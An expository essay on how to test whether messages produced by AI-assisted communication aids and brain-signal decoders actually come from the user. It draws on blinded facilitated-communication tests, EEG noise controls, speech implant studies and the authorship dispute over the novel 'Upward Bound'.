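The best check is a question whose answer the assistant cannot easily predict. The assistant can easily answer "Are you sure?" with another "Of course!", but "What time do you need to be home?" has many possible answers. If eight times are equally plausible and the user enters "9" without help, that single character gives the friend three bits of useful information from the user. For less urgent messages, Frisch and colleagues suggest that users review their own logs and rate how well the AI-assisted messages expressed what they meant, but acknowledge that intent remains difficult to measure.

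A low score does not prove that the assistant substituted its own message for the user's, because people often say predictable things. Someone who types very slowly has good reason to keep to short, common phrases, so treating every low score as substitution would penalize slow typists most. It would also penalize more people as prediction improved, even if they still said what they meant.

A long series of low scores is more worrying, but it could come from an assistant that ignores the user or from one that knows them well. Telling these apart requires both a blinded test of the assistant and a comparison with what it produces when the user enters nothing.

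## Blinded tests for messages written with AI

An experimenter can test whether a message depends on the user by giving the user something to say that the assistant has no other way of obtaining. Most of the design already exists in two fields. Tests of facilitated communication (FC) supply the open, blinded and false-cue conditions. Researchers who turn brain recordings into text also replace the recording with random noise and check whether the text gets worse. Both methods are published practice in their fields, but combining them to test a communication aid is an inference, and so is the advice below about targets, profiles and aides.

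Frisch and colleagues observe that research on AI in assistive technology tends to focus on optimizing predictive models for speed. Weinberg and colleagues studied an AI-equipped aid in everyday use through autoethnography, in which a researcher analyses their own experience. They drew on Weinberg's account and usage records, but did not test whether he could convey answers hidden from the assistant.

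### The test conditions

Suppose a user looks at a picture of a candle, and a partner who has not seen it asks what it shows. The user enters a clue, and the assistant turns it into a spoken sentence. The experimenter can vary what the assistant receives.

| Condition | What the assistant receives | If the answer is "candle" | If it is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant informed | The user's clue and the word "candle" | The equipment works, but the user may have contributed nothing | The equipment is faulty, or the clue misled the assistant |
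| Assistant uninformed | The user's clue | Over many trials, the information must have come from the user | The information did not get through, for any of several reasons |
| Assistant given a false cue | The user's clue and the word "spoon" | The clue outweighed the false cue | "Spoon" means that the assistant followed the false cue |
| User's input removed | Nothing from the user | The assistant guessed, or the answer leaked | This is what the assistant says by itself |
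| User's input replaced by noise | Random selections, or a clue from another trial | The assistant guessed, or the answer leaked | If the sentence is still fluent, fluency is no sign of the user's involvement |
| User works alone | There is no assistant | The user knows the answer and can express it | The task is too hard, or the user has no practical way to answer unaided |

The experimenter can measure the no-user baseline by removing the user's input or replacing it with noise. If an assistant names the right object in 60% of trials with the user's input but only 25% without it, it is passing on a good deal from the user. If it would have managed 58% without the input, the user has added almost nothing. For an aid that offers a menu of replies, the experimenter can get a baseline by having the aid speak its top suggestion or by picking a reply at random.

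The false cue should go wherever the assistant normally gets its context. An engineer could add "I think it's a spoon" to the transcript without the user hearing it. Testers can vary the cue's strength between trials, more finely than anyone could adjust a facilitator's expectations, to find out how much misleading context it takes to override the user.

The user should also try the task alone, because an assistant can make the user's performance worse. The Finnish girl, for example, could write "teddy eats honey" on her own but not with a facilitator. Messages that the user typed in full before any suggestion appeared do not need this kind of test, since the log already shows where the words came from.

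### What software makes easier and harder

The Finnish researchers had to rely on facilitators keeping their eyes closed. With software, an engineer can record everything the assistant received and check afterwards whether it included the answer. That record may be long, since an assistant might draw on a transcript, a camera, a calendar, a saved profile and earlier conversations. An experimenter who says "Now look at the candle" near the microphone gives away the answer.

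An experimenter can also run the assistant 1,000 times on the partner's question before the user arrives, count how often it gives each answer, and choose targets that it cannot predict. Experimenters who tested FC could only judge for themselves how guessable their pictures were. However, repeated runs need a fixed version of the model, and a company that hosts the model may update it between sessions.

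Replaying a user's recorded input with a different assistant is most informative about what the user entered before the first assistant offered anything. If the user typed "wax" before any suggestion appeared, an engineer can feed the same three letters to another assistant and compare the results. But if the user then chose the third suggestion on the screen, the third suggestion in the replay may be a different sentence, which the user never saw and might have rejected.

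Blinded tests are difficult to design mainly because language models predict ordinary answers well. "What would you like to drink?" is a poor question because "coffee" is a good guess for almost anyone, and so is "What is your sister called?" if her name is in the user's profile. A good test asks for something arbitrary, such as an object, a colour or the number of a box. A computer should choose the answers at random, because people who try to make up a random sequence tend to avoid repeats, which makes the next item easier to predict. The assistant's memory also needs clearing between trials.

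Trials that use only equally likely targets leave out the messages most at risk. A user may be able to choose between a candle and a spoon but struggle to get the assistant to say that the candle is in the fridge. A second series of trials should therefore use answers that the assistant finds unlikely, including refusals and sentences where one small word reverses the meaning.

### Blinding the people who help

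A relative may have written the user's profile, and a therapist may have chosen the keywords on the screen. An aide may type instructions to the assistant or operate the device, as a researcher did for one woman in the study of AI-suggested jokes. Hiding the picture from the software achieves little if an aide has seen it and can edit the prompt.

Aides should finish the profile and any standing instructions before the computer draws the targets, and the experimenter should then lock them. An aide who has to stay, perhaps to position a switch or read out letters, must not see the picture or hear anyone describe it. The partner should not know the answer either, since someone who expects "candle" may ask leading questions or interpret an unclear reply as correct. As in the FC tests, whoever scores the answers should not know which condition they came from.

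False cues can also distinguish an aide's influence from the software's. Suppose the user sees a candle, the aide sees a key, and the transcript mentions a spoon. If the message names the key, the answer probably came from the aide, even if the assistant wrote the sentence. If it names the spoon, the assistant followed the transcript. An experimenter who blinded only the software might credit the user with the aide's answers.

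### An example with 20 trials

An experimenter chooses pictures of a candle, a key, a sock and a spoon, and gives the assistant the list. With no input from the user, the assistant names each object about a quarter of the time. In each of 20 trials, a computer draws one of the four pictures at random and shows it only to the user, who enters whatever they normally would. The assistant names the right object 12 times.

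If the user's input made no difference, the assistant would be right about five times. The probability of at least 12 correct answers would be

Σ C(20, *k*) × (1/4)^*k* × (3/4)^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 12 to *k* = 20

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials are correct. The sum is 0.00094, or about one in 1,070. This is not the probability that the user contributed nothing. It is how often an assistant that ignored the user would do this well by luck. The experimenter must also decide on 20 trials in advance, because stopping whenever the score looks good makes a lucky pass more likely.

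The result depends heavily on the four answers being equally plausible. If something in the context let the assistant rule out two of them each time, it would guess right half the time and get 12 or more correct by luck in 25% of such tests.

If there was no leak, a pass is strong evidence that the user can affect what the aid says, but it gives a less precise measure of how often they succeed. Twelve out of 20 is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. Some of the 12 were probably lucky guesses. If each clue either conveyed the answer or left the assistant guessing, the user probably conveyed about nine answers, and the assistant guessed the other three correctly.

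The 60% is not an estimate of how often everyday messages are right. In ordinary conversation, context may help the assistant do better, but it may also lead it to an answer the user does not want. The test also doesn't assess tone or any details that the assistant adds to a correct answer. If the aid produces "It's a candle, like the ones at Grandma's", a pass is evidence only that the user meant a candle. A new version of the model may need a new test.

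Eight of the 20 sentences were wrong, and they probably sounded as fluent as the others. A partner could ask an important question twice, clearing the assistant's memory in between. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three options, two matching answers are right 87% of the time. But errors may not be independent, since a user who misunderstood the question once may well misunderstand it again.

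A poor score after only 20 trials is weak evidence that the user contributes nothing. Luck alone would produce nine or more correct answers only 4% of the time. But a user who conveyed the answer in one trial out of five, with the assistant guessing in the rest, would reach nine only about 40% of the time. Detecting a small contribution takes many more trials, possibly more than a user who types by scanning can manage.

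### Text from brain recordings and from noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research teams have connected EEG software to a pretrained language model and reported that the combined system could reproduce sentences people were reading. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results depended on the EEG at all.

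Jo and colleagues used recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles to train three systems, each built on a different language model. They trained some versions on the real recordings and others on random numbers, then tested every version on both. The table shows results for two of the language models, BART and T5. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the sentence the person read.

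| Training input | Test input | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 15.95 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 15.54 |

BART did slightly better when it had never received any brain activity. T5 did about one point better with real recordings throughout than with noise throughout, and half a point better on a second selection of the data. The EEG may therefore have helped T5 a little.

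The output could be fluent and completely wrong. For a film review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the BART system produced this sentence from the EEG: "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The version trained on noise also produced a biography, of someone with a degree from the University of Virginia.

Earlier studies had reported much higher scores because they used teacher forcing during the test. After each prediction, the software received the correct word from the real sentence, even if it had predicted a different one, and then had to predict only the next word. With teacher forcing, BART scored 39.31 on EEG and 39.69 on noise. Supplying the earlier words is fair when testing word prediction on a communication aid, because the user has already typed them. It is unfair when the software has to produce the whole sentence,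 because it reveals most of the answer, much like an FC trial in which the facilitator has seen the picture.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem with these recordings, but it has not shown that EEG contains nothing useful. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same recordings and found no significant difference between their results with EEG and with noise. They attributed this partly to day-to-day changes in EEG, and made new recordings in which people silently recalled the same sentences on several occasions over eight days. Instead of word overlap, they measured the correlation between a numerical representation of the EEG and one of the sentence. The eight models reached correlations of 0.09 to 0.17 with real EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise. This is evidence that EEG carries some information about the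 sentence, but matching a repeated sentence is much easier than writing out a new one.

A system can ignore its input even without teacher forcing. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pure noise to an earlier system that doesn't use teacher forcing, and it still produced fluent sentences with the same stock openings. Their own system produces disordered fragments from noise, which would at least be an obvious failure on a communication aid.

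But a system that fails on noise may just be reacting to unfamiliar input. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats such a failure as weak evidence that the system reads anything specific from the brain. The survey also describes shuffling, in which researchers pair each real recording with the wrong sentence. The equivalent for an aid would be to give it the user's clue from another trial, which looks like normal input but contains no information about the current picture.

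Noise can also keep more information than the experimenter intended. The survey reports an audit of software that uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. When inputs varied in length, the software picked the right item 90.6% of the time from real recordings and 66.3% from noise. When all inputs had the same length, those rates fell to 5.10% and 1.53%, so much of the earlier accuracy came from length. On an aid that expands initials, the assistant could still infer from three random letters that the sentence has three words. The user supplied that number, so the experimenter has to decide whether to count it as part of the user's contribution.

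*EEGHyena2* (2026) shows that a decoder can outscore its baseline without recovering more of a sentence's content. The new decoder and a language model without EEG both received the correct opening words of each sentence. The decoder scored 1.58 points higher on a measure that rewards words in the right order, but the language model recovered slightly more of the meaningful words after the opening. Every method in the comparison found fewer than 3% of those words. For a communication aid, it would therefore be better to score whether the output conveys the fact the user had to convey than how closely its wording matches a reference sentence.

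*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its software extracts keywords from the EEG, and a language model then builds a sentence around them. The study compared these keywords with random ones and with the correct ones, and concluded that the EEG does contribute information about the particular sentence. The same comparison could also test an aid that expands keywords. If "yes mum drive" and three random words from the user's vocabulary led to the same reply about Friday, the reply would not depend on the user's keywords.

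### How speech implants separate signal from correction

Speech implants also rely on language models, but the evidence that their output comes from the user is much stronger. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to speak, software estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he was attempting. Language models then assembled the sounds into words and sentences.

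Card and colleagues reported separate error rates for the sounds, before any language model had corrected them, and for the finished words. In one task, the man tried to say a sentence shown on a screen, while the decoder received only his brain activity. This is effectively a message-passing test with an uninformed assistant. In the last five test sessions, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, 2.5% of the words were wrong, which is far fewer errors than a language model could make by guessing.

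The language model's share of the work can still be large. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites an implant from 2021 whose median word error rate fell by 35 percentage points when its developers added a language model. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, an implant for Mandarin got 61.5% of characters right from brain activity alone and 73.1% with a language model. The corrected text was closer to the sentence the user was trying to say, so these improvements are not evidence of substitution. But when developers give only the final figure, readers cannot tell how much the software corrected. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis*, an announcement about an implant for typing with attempted finger movements, gives a word error rate of 1.6% after a language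 model processed the letters.

Researchers can sometimes remove the part of the software that might produce the result by itself. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an implant could pick up silent counting. They asked people with implants to count coloured shapes, without telling them to count in words. An ordinary language model might turn a doubtful signal into "one, two, three" because those words usually follow one another, so the researchers used a model that contained only numbers and predicted each one independently of its neighbours. For both participants in this analysis, the decoded numbers still rose during the trial. They did not rise when the researchers applied the same method to recordings of other sentences.

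An engineer could run a similar test on a communication aid by switching off its access to the transcript or the profile and checking which messages are still correct. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, warns that strong language models can hide errors in the signal behind plausible text. It recommends interfaces that distinguish what the brain activity supports from what the model has inferred. A communication aid would do the same if it had a screen showing the conversation partner the user's own words.

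### Checking messages with no known answer

Most everyday messages have no picture or prompt to compare them with. Frisch and colleagues call measuring the user's intent "a significant methodological challenge" and propose several partial measures, though they have not tested their suggestions for AI features with AAC users. One measure is to have a language model judge whether a generated message means the same as the intended one. This requires a record of what the user intended, so it works best in a laboratory where researchers give participants a communicative goal. The judge can also be wrong. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that measures of similarity in meaning may score a sentence well even if a name has changed or a "not" is missing.

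Experimenters can also plant wrong drafts and measure how often the user accepts them. Each planted draft should contradict something the user has just typed or a fact they have just learned, so that the experimenter knows it is wrong. If the user types "not Friday", for example, the experimenter could replace the assistant's draft with "Friday works for me". Some planted drafts should contain obvious mistakes, and others should contain small additions and omissions that are easier to miss. The aid must hold back any planted draft that the user accepts, so that it never reaches a real friend or doctor.

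A user who rejects all 20 planted drafts might still accept up to about 14% of wrong drafts in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the test provides a button for "wrong" but the user normally has to retype the whole sentence, they will probably reject more drafts in the test than in normal use. The user should agree beforehand to a test that includes wrong drafts, but someone who expects them may read more carefully than usual. Spreading a few wrong drafts over several weeks would reduce this effect.

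Users can also review their own messages. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a man with an implant used the decoder at home and rated each sentence it wrote, usually immediately after he said it. The researchers asked him to be strict enough to reject "cats" if he had said "cat". Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as completely correct, corrected another 12.9% himself, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7% were wrong. He also took regular tests with sentences on a screen, so the researchers did not have to rely only on his ratings. He could give those ratings by looking at buttons with fixed labels, which the language model could not reword.

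Reviews become less reliable when they happen later or when other people infer some of what the user meant. In the 2024 implant study, the researchers confirmed what the man had meant for 925 of 1,189 conversational sentences by asking him, examining the decoded speech sounds, and considering the context. Context is the weakest evidence of the three because a language model uses it too, so a researcher who relies on it may accept the model's plausible mistakes. For one session, they checked all 43 sentences with him and found that 2.5% of the words were wrong.

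A researcher could check how reliable a user's reviews are by slipping a few altered messages into the log and seeing whether the user notices. Frisch and colleagues suggest recording when users accept a draft that is close enough and when they feel they have to edit it. A user who rates a message "close enough" could then say what was missing, since acceptance alone would not show this.

Finally, researchers can test whether a message achieves its purpose. Frisch and colleagues propose tasks in which the user has to convey a specific idea or request an action. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a similar test of software that reconstructs stories from brain scans. Independent readers saw only the reconstruction and answered questions about the story the person in the scanner had heard. The wording could differ from the original as long as readers learned what happened.

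Success is informative only if the task depends on something only the user knows. An assistant could successfully order a coffee without any help from the user. In a better task, the user might see keys go into one of eight identical boxes and have to tell a partner which box to open. The partner can ask questions and make guesses, as in any aided conversation, and the user can answer in whatever way works. The experimenter should then repeat the task with the user's input to the aid replaced by noise, and with the partner unable to see the user. If the partner still finds the keys much more often than one time in eight, the answer is coming from somewhere other than the user's input.

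## How much proof of authorship a message needs

It would be rude for a friend to demand blinded trials before accepting that an AI-assisted reply to a dinner invitation is the user's own, but a surgeon has reason to ask for more evidence when the message is consent to an operation. Burden of proof here covers what people assume about whether a message is the user's when nobody has checked, who must produce evidence if someone objects, and how strong that evidence must be.

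People who speak rarely have to think about proving authorship, because listeners assume their words are their own. Many people wrongly gave facilitated communication (FC) the same trust, while people who type every word themselves often don't receive it.

### Two ways of being wrong

The authorities removed Betsy Wheaton from her home after facilitated messages accused her father and brother of sexual abuse. The Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Howard Shane of Boston Children's Hospital tested the messages. He showed pictures separately to Betsy, who was 16, and to the facilitator, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones. Every correct answer named what the facilitator had seen.

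In a New Jersey case, Anna Stubblefield, a Rutgers University professor, said that a severely disabled man, whom court records call D.J., had agreed through FC to sexual activity with her. A court had already declared him legally incapacitated. Kancir, a critic of these methods, writes in *The Plastic Letter Board* that D.J.'s mother and brother became suspicious and asked him questions that he should have been able to answer and Stubblefield should not. The facilitated answers were wrong. A jury convicted Stubblefield, but an appellate court ordered a new trial in 2017 (State v. Stubblefield), and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. If the typed words were her own, D.J. had not consented through them, however sincerely she believed that he had.

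The opposite error is to doubt someone who really is the author. The doctors who took Chil's protests for raving left him in pain for three days. For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine literate adults who use speaking communication aids independently. None of them used AI to produce their speech. One, John, said people had come up to him after major speeches to ask how the "so called machine" knew what to say. When another, Kadeem, tried to sort out a problem with his bank, its agents hung up on him because they thought he was an AI.

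It is hard to say how common this second error is, because a person nobody believes seldom leaves a public record, whereas a false accusation may end up in court.

People on both sides of the FC dispute say they are defending the same right. Heyworth and colleagues, who defend FC, cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN disability convention to support a right to communicate by one's preferred means. In The Transmitter's *How one communication tool may fail some autistic people*, Ralf Schlosser, who led the reviews of letterboard methods, calls overlaying one's own voice on someone else's "a human rights violation". These positions are compatible, because a person goes unheard both when others ignore their words and when others listen to a helper's words instead.

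### Whether proof should rise with the stakes

It seems obvious that a more important message needs more proof, but this is only partly right. Let *q* be the probability that a message is the user's own, *C* the harm done by acting on it if it is not, and *D* the harm done by ignoring it if it is. Acting on the message does less harm on average when (1 − *q*)*C* is smaller than *qD*, which means when

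*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

The threshold for acting on a message depends on the ratio between the harm of wrongly acting on it and the harm of wrongly ignoring it. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, whether both are trivial or both are disastrous. It rises to 90% if wrongly acting would do nine times as much harm as wrongly ignoring the message, and falls to 10% if wrongly ignoring it would do nine times as much harm as wrongly acting.

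Large harms are a reason to check before deciding. Suppose *q* is 90% and the errors are equally bad. If each error would do one unit of harm, acting on the message without checking does 0.1 units of harm on average, so a check makes little sense if its effort is as bad for the user as half a unit of harm. If each error would do 1,000 units of harm, the average is 100, and even a long check is worthwhile.

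During a medical procedure, "Stop, that hurts" needs less proof of authorship than "Go ahead," even if both come from the same device. Pausing for a minute does little harm if the request to stop was a mistake, but carrying on could injure the user if it was real. A nurse should therefore stop on slight evidence and then find out more.

| Message | Harm if people wrongly credit it to the user | Harm if people wrongly doubt it | Reasonable response |
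|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I'd love to!" | An unwanted evening out | A missed evening and an insult | Accept it |
| "Stop, that hurts" | A short delay | Pain or injury | Stop, then ask |
| Consent to planned surgery | An operation the user did not choose | Delayed or lost treatment | Ask again without the assistant |
| An accusation of abuse | An innocent person loses their family or liberty | The abuse continues | Keep the user safe while someone independent checks |

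The responses in the table are inferences, and nobody can put exact figures on these harms, which fall on different people. The user does most of the checking, which can be exhausting at 1.7 words a minute, so a good check requires as little typing as possible. Before planned surgery, a clinician could switch off the assistant and have the user answer with a nod or with fixed "yes" and "no" buttons. Asking both "Do you want the operation?" and "Would you rather wait?" would help, because someone who says yes to everything would contradict themselves. In an emergency, waiting may be as dangerous as operating, so the threshold for proof is lower. There is also less time to check.

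Testimony allows more time, so a court could order the parties to preserve the device's log and the version of the model, and could ask the witness about details that neither the assistant nor any helper has seen. The court should not treat a failed check as proof that nothing happened. Shane's test showed that Betsy Wheaton had not made the accusations, but it did not show what had or had not happened to her.

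### Who has to produce the evidence

Schlosser told The Transmitter that advocates of letterboard methods have to show that the messages come from the autistic person. This is reasonable because advocates make the claim, teach the methods, and have access to people who use them. After the failure of facilitated communication, it is also no longer reasonable to assume that the autistic person is the author when a helper holds the board and knows what answer to expect. In *What's Wrong with Facilitated Communication?*, Escher accepts that many autistic people can do more than others presume, but argues that the risks create a "moral duty to demand proof".

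Professional bodies mostly agree. ASHA advises against FC and the Rapid Prompting Method. In June 2026 the National Autism Center and the May Institute issued a joint position statement on FC, the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, they concluded that there is no established evidence that any of the three reliably produces independent communication.

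In their January 2026 commentary, Jaswal and colleagues said that they wanted research with a different aim from that of message-passing studies, and that a randomized controlled trial would not be appropriate at this stage. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism quotes them as arguing that a lack of message-passing evidence does not show that assisted teaching never leads to independent typing. They know people who now type by themselves and give the teaching some of the credit, and they say that learning to do so can take years.

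This is a good argument for studying the teaching, but it does not show who is writing the messages during it. A speller could learn where the letters are, and eventually learn to write, from sessions in which the helper was unknowingly composing the sentences. Independent typing also seems to be rare. Soma Mukhopadhyay, who developed the Rapid Prompting Method, told the New York Times that about 15 of the thousands of people she had trained had gone on to write or type on their own. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is less than 1%. Some of the others may be writing their own messages on a board that someone else holds, but their families cannot tell from those 15 successes.

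David Amaral, who commissioned the commentary, takes a position between the two. After attending a conference of adults who communicate with letterboards, tablets or keyboards, he had the impression that there was little or no manipulation, though he called this anecdotal and said he was not an expert in the area. He supports large-scale testing, using message passing and other methods, which would shift much of the burden from individual families to researchers and funders. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, is already running blinded tests of assisted spelling. She argues that people should weigh the risk of influence against the risk of underestimating someone who understands.

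Many advocates start by presuming competence, which means assuming that people who cannot speak may understand and have something to say. Elizabeth Vosseller, the founder of Spelling to Communicate, points out that people once dismissed deaf people as cognitively impaired. Heyworth and colleagues cite research in which autistic people who scored poorly on language-based intelligence tests did much better on visual ones. They call it "epistemological violence" when researchers interpret failed message-passing tests as evidence that a speller cannot communicate.

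They are right that a failed test does not show this, but we can presume that a person is competent without presuming that they wrote a particular message. A teacher can talk to a pupil as an intelligent young man, offer him books and wait for his answers, while still doubting that a sentence on a letterboard is his. If he does understand everything around him, it is even more important to find out whether he wrote it, because he may be listening, with no way to object, while someone else announces his opinions.

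Mukhopadhyay says she often sees enthusiastic parents guide what their children spell on the board, but that it would be wrong for her to come between parent and child. If the teacher won't correct the guiding and the parent can't feel that they are doing it, only the child is left to object.

### Ethical objections to testing

The title of Autism Spectrum News' *Why Message-Passing Tests Are Unethical* states a view that many practitioners share. Mukhopadhyay and others refuse to take part in blinded tests because they think having to prove themselves to sceptics puts undue stress on severely disabled people. This ethical objection would apply even if the tests were perfectly accurate, because nobody asks speaking people to pass a test before listening to them, and someone who fails might lose the only means of communication their family accepts.

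The possible loss is a reason to decide before the test what will happen after a failure. If the plan is to try another aid, keep teaching the person to read, and go on talking to them as before, they have much less to lose. It would also help to describe the test accurately, as a test of what a speller and a helper produce together. It is fair for the helper to carry most of the burden, because the helper is the one who claims not to be choosing the letters.

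Consent is more difficult, because nobody knows whether a "yes" or "no" to the test spelled on the letterboard comes from the speller or the helper. Testers could look for agreement or refusal in behaviour that is undisputedly the speller's own, such as staying at the table or pushing the board away, and could stop as soon as the speller seems unhappy. A legal guardian may also have to agree, and that guardian is often the parent who holds the board.

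Some families do agree to informal tests. *News Roundup Part II, January-July 2026* (2026), on a website run by critics of FC, describes one that a Wall Street Journal reporter arranged in June 2026. According to the roundup, the reporter showed a boy three short words while his instructor was out of the room, and he spelled one of them, "olive", after she returned. A guess would almost never produce that word, so the result is interesting if the instructor hadn't learned it. But it is unclear whether she or the boy's mother had any input into the arrangements. Copying a word one has just seen is also much easier than composing a message about it.

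### The dispute over *Upward Bound*

In March 2026 Hogarth, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published *Upward Bound*, a novel set in a Californian day centre for disabled adults. Its named author, Woody Brown, is a 28-year-old autistic man with very little speech. He communicates by pointing to letters on a board while his mother, Mary, holds it and says the words aloud. The book became a bestseller after he and his mother appeared on NBC's *Today* show.

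Writing in The Atlantic in April, Daniel Engber raised doubts about its authorship. The Irish Times' *In all topics, asking difficult questions is uncomfortable* (2026) reports that he watched the television footage at quarter speed, and Brown's finger appeared to be tapping letters unrelated to the sentences his mother was saying. Katharine Beals, a linguist and longstanding critic of these methods, reached the same conclusion. Brown replied by email, through his mother, that such scepticism failed to presume intelligence in disabled people. Hogarth would not say whether it had done anything to verify authorship before publication.

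Brown's universities had treated the work as his. *Alumnus Woody Brown is now a New York Times bestselling author* (Castillo, 2026), an article for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), calls him UCLA's first minimally speaking graduate and says he earned top honours in English. He then took a master's degree in writing at Columbia University. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), his mother attended every class there and helped him compose his manuscripts on the letterboard.

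*The Woody Brown Saga Required A Number Of Institutional Failures* (Singal, 2026) quotes two novelists who taught Brown and defended his authorship to Engber. Rivka Galchen, who worked with Brown and his mother for four semesters at Columbia, said her early worry had faded and she did not know whether other students used AI or had girlfriends who wrote their prose. "I feel like I have to take it on faith," she said. Mona Simpson, who supervised an early draft at UCLA, had no doubts about his authorship, but thought his mother might have learned to "intuit some of what he's intending".

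Galchen is right that teachers trust all their students to some extent. But if she suspected another student of using AI, she could ask that student to discuss a scene or write a page in her office. She could not do this with Brown unless his mother was there. Simpson's suggestion could describe real joint construction, as when Chil's wife guessed the muffin, provided Brown could reject a wrong guess and his mother would notice.

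Singal thinks that, given the history of FC, any reasonable observer should assume Mary Brown is writing the messages, and he blames the institutions for not asking whether she was. The Irish Times columnist also thinks academics, publishers and interviewers had a greater duty to ask than book reviewers. Each of these groups could assume that someone else had already checked.

If the finger and the words do not match, the footage is strong evidence about who wrote the sentences in it. It is weaker evidence about the novel, which nobody filmed Brown writing. The polished prose does not help much either, since the question is which of two people produced it. A short message-passing test would give readers much better evidence. According to The Irish Times, nobody independent has ever tested whether he can communicate without his mother present, or apparently asked to. A June interview in the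 Los Angeles Review of Books attributes to Brown the statement that some readers were convinced he was "a puppet for the actual author". Those words were produced by the same method, so they cannot settle the question either.

A novel can have higher stakes than it seems to. Readers can enjoy it whoever wrote it, but if it convinces them that the method works, they may then accept what other people spell about their medical care or where they want to live. This belief is already affecting policy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed spellers to a federal autism panel in 2026. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the panel passed a resolution that calls "robust" communication programmes essential and includes language from one of those spellers, Elizabeth Bonker, who also wants the health department to support training in assisted spelling. In New York, a proposed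 Communication Bill of Rights would give people a legal right to use assisted spelling. This right could stop others from taking away a person's letterboard, but a hospital or court would still need to decide whether to rely on what the person spelled with it.

### What AI adds to the doubt

AI gives listeners a new reason to doubt that AAC users are the source of their own messages. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, distinguish actual inauthenticity, when a language model writes something plausible that the user did not mean, from presumed inauthenticity, when listeners wrongly assume that a message is not the user's own. Zisk, who uses AAC, and Niemeijer both work for AssistiveWare, which makes AAC apps. They cite an article by Christine Holyfield and Kevin Williams for AAC users' concern about "undue judgment regarding authorship". An invented detail that would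 only embarrass another person may strengthen listeners' suspicion that an AAC user's messages are not their own.

John told Beneteau and colleagues that his main fear about AI was that it would say things AAC users would not say, or strengthen the belief that these users do not express their own thoughts. Jade, another participant, did not want AI because she wanted to use her own words. Renee said autocorrect already inserted words that made no sense, which could further confuse listeners unused to a synthetic voice.

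Beneteau and colleagues did these interviews to help design what they call mimetic agents, AI systems that look and sound like a particular person and can attend meetings for them. AAC users know a lot about speaking through a machine. They prepare phrases before a meeting, rehearse how the voice will pronounce them, and often send an email afterwards to clear up misunderstandings. Based on the interviews, the researchers recommend that listeners always be able to tell speech written by a person from speech generated by an AI. They suggest watermarking, which adds a signal that lets software recognize AI output, and a short explanation of how an agent produces what it says.

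A watermark could easily make things worse for someone like Kadeem. He fears that laws intended to detect AI will harm people who use AAC, because a synthetic voice speaks their words even when they have typed every letter. A detector for synthetic sound would flag all of them. The watermark would have to apply to the wording instead, but AI-generated wording can still say exactly what the user meant, as when the user types "yes home by 9" and the assistant supplies the grammar. Listeners might dismiss that sentence if they saw it labeled "AI-generated", and a reply the user selected by accident could carry the same label.

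A more useful disclosure would state what the user did, such as "typed by me" or "I typed four words and approved this sentence". Some of the nine already give such explanations, and they decide what to explain. Jade explains before each meeting how she communicates, and Renee holds up her phone so that people can read along. For small talk, it seems fair to leave that decision to the user, since speaking people don't have to announce that software corrected their emails. A doctor recording consent has a stronger claim to know how much of the answer the assistant wrote.

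An agent that attends a meeting alone needs stricter rules because its owner is not there to correct it. It might repeat a statement its owner wrote beforehand, or make up an answer to a question its owner never considered. Colleagues can reasonably attribute the prepared statement to the owner, but should treat the new answer as a prediction until the owner confirms it. Beneteau and colleagues suggest that agents flag possible misunderstandings for follow-up, which would give the owner a chance to confirm the answer.

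In their advice for AssistiveWare, Zisk and Niemeijer recommend judging each use of AI separately. They think language models will mainly benefit fully literate people with significant motor disabilities, who may find it easier to check a message than to type one. They worry more about people who are still learning to write, since checking a draft takes the same skills that drafting would have taught them. They say experienced users have a right to weigh the trade-offs for themselves, and they criticize companies that add AI features without telling users or letting them opt out. The conference website of ISAAC, the international society for AAC, has a nearly identical summary of their argument, but it is listed as a talk, not as the society's policy. Zisk and Niemeijer don't propose a test of authorship or say how much proof a message needs.

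### Testing the device before testing the user

The maker of a communication aid can produce evidence much more easily than its users can. Before selling an aid, a company could test it in blinded, false-cue and no-user trials, and publish how often its messages followed what volunteers were trying to say. If the aid always offered "Yes, I'd love to!" first, whatever the user had typed, the company could fix this before anyone relied on it. Users would then not have to keep proving that the aid's messages express what they mean.

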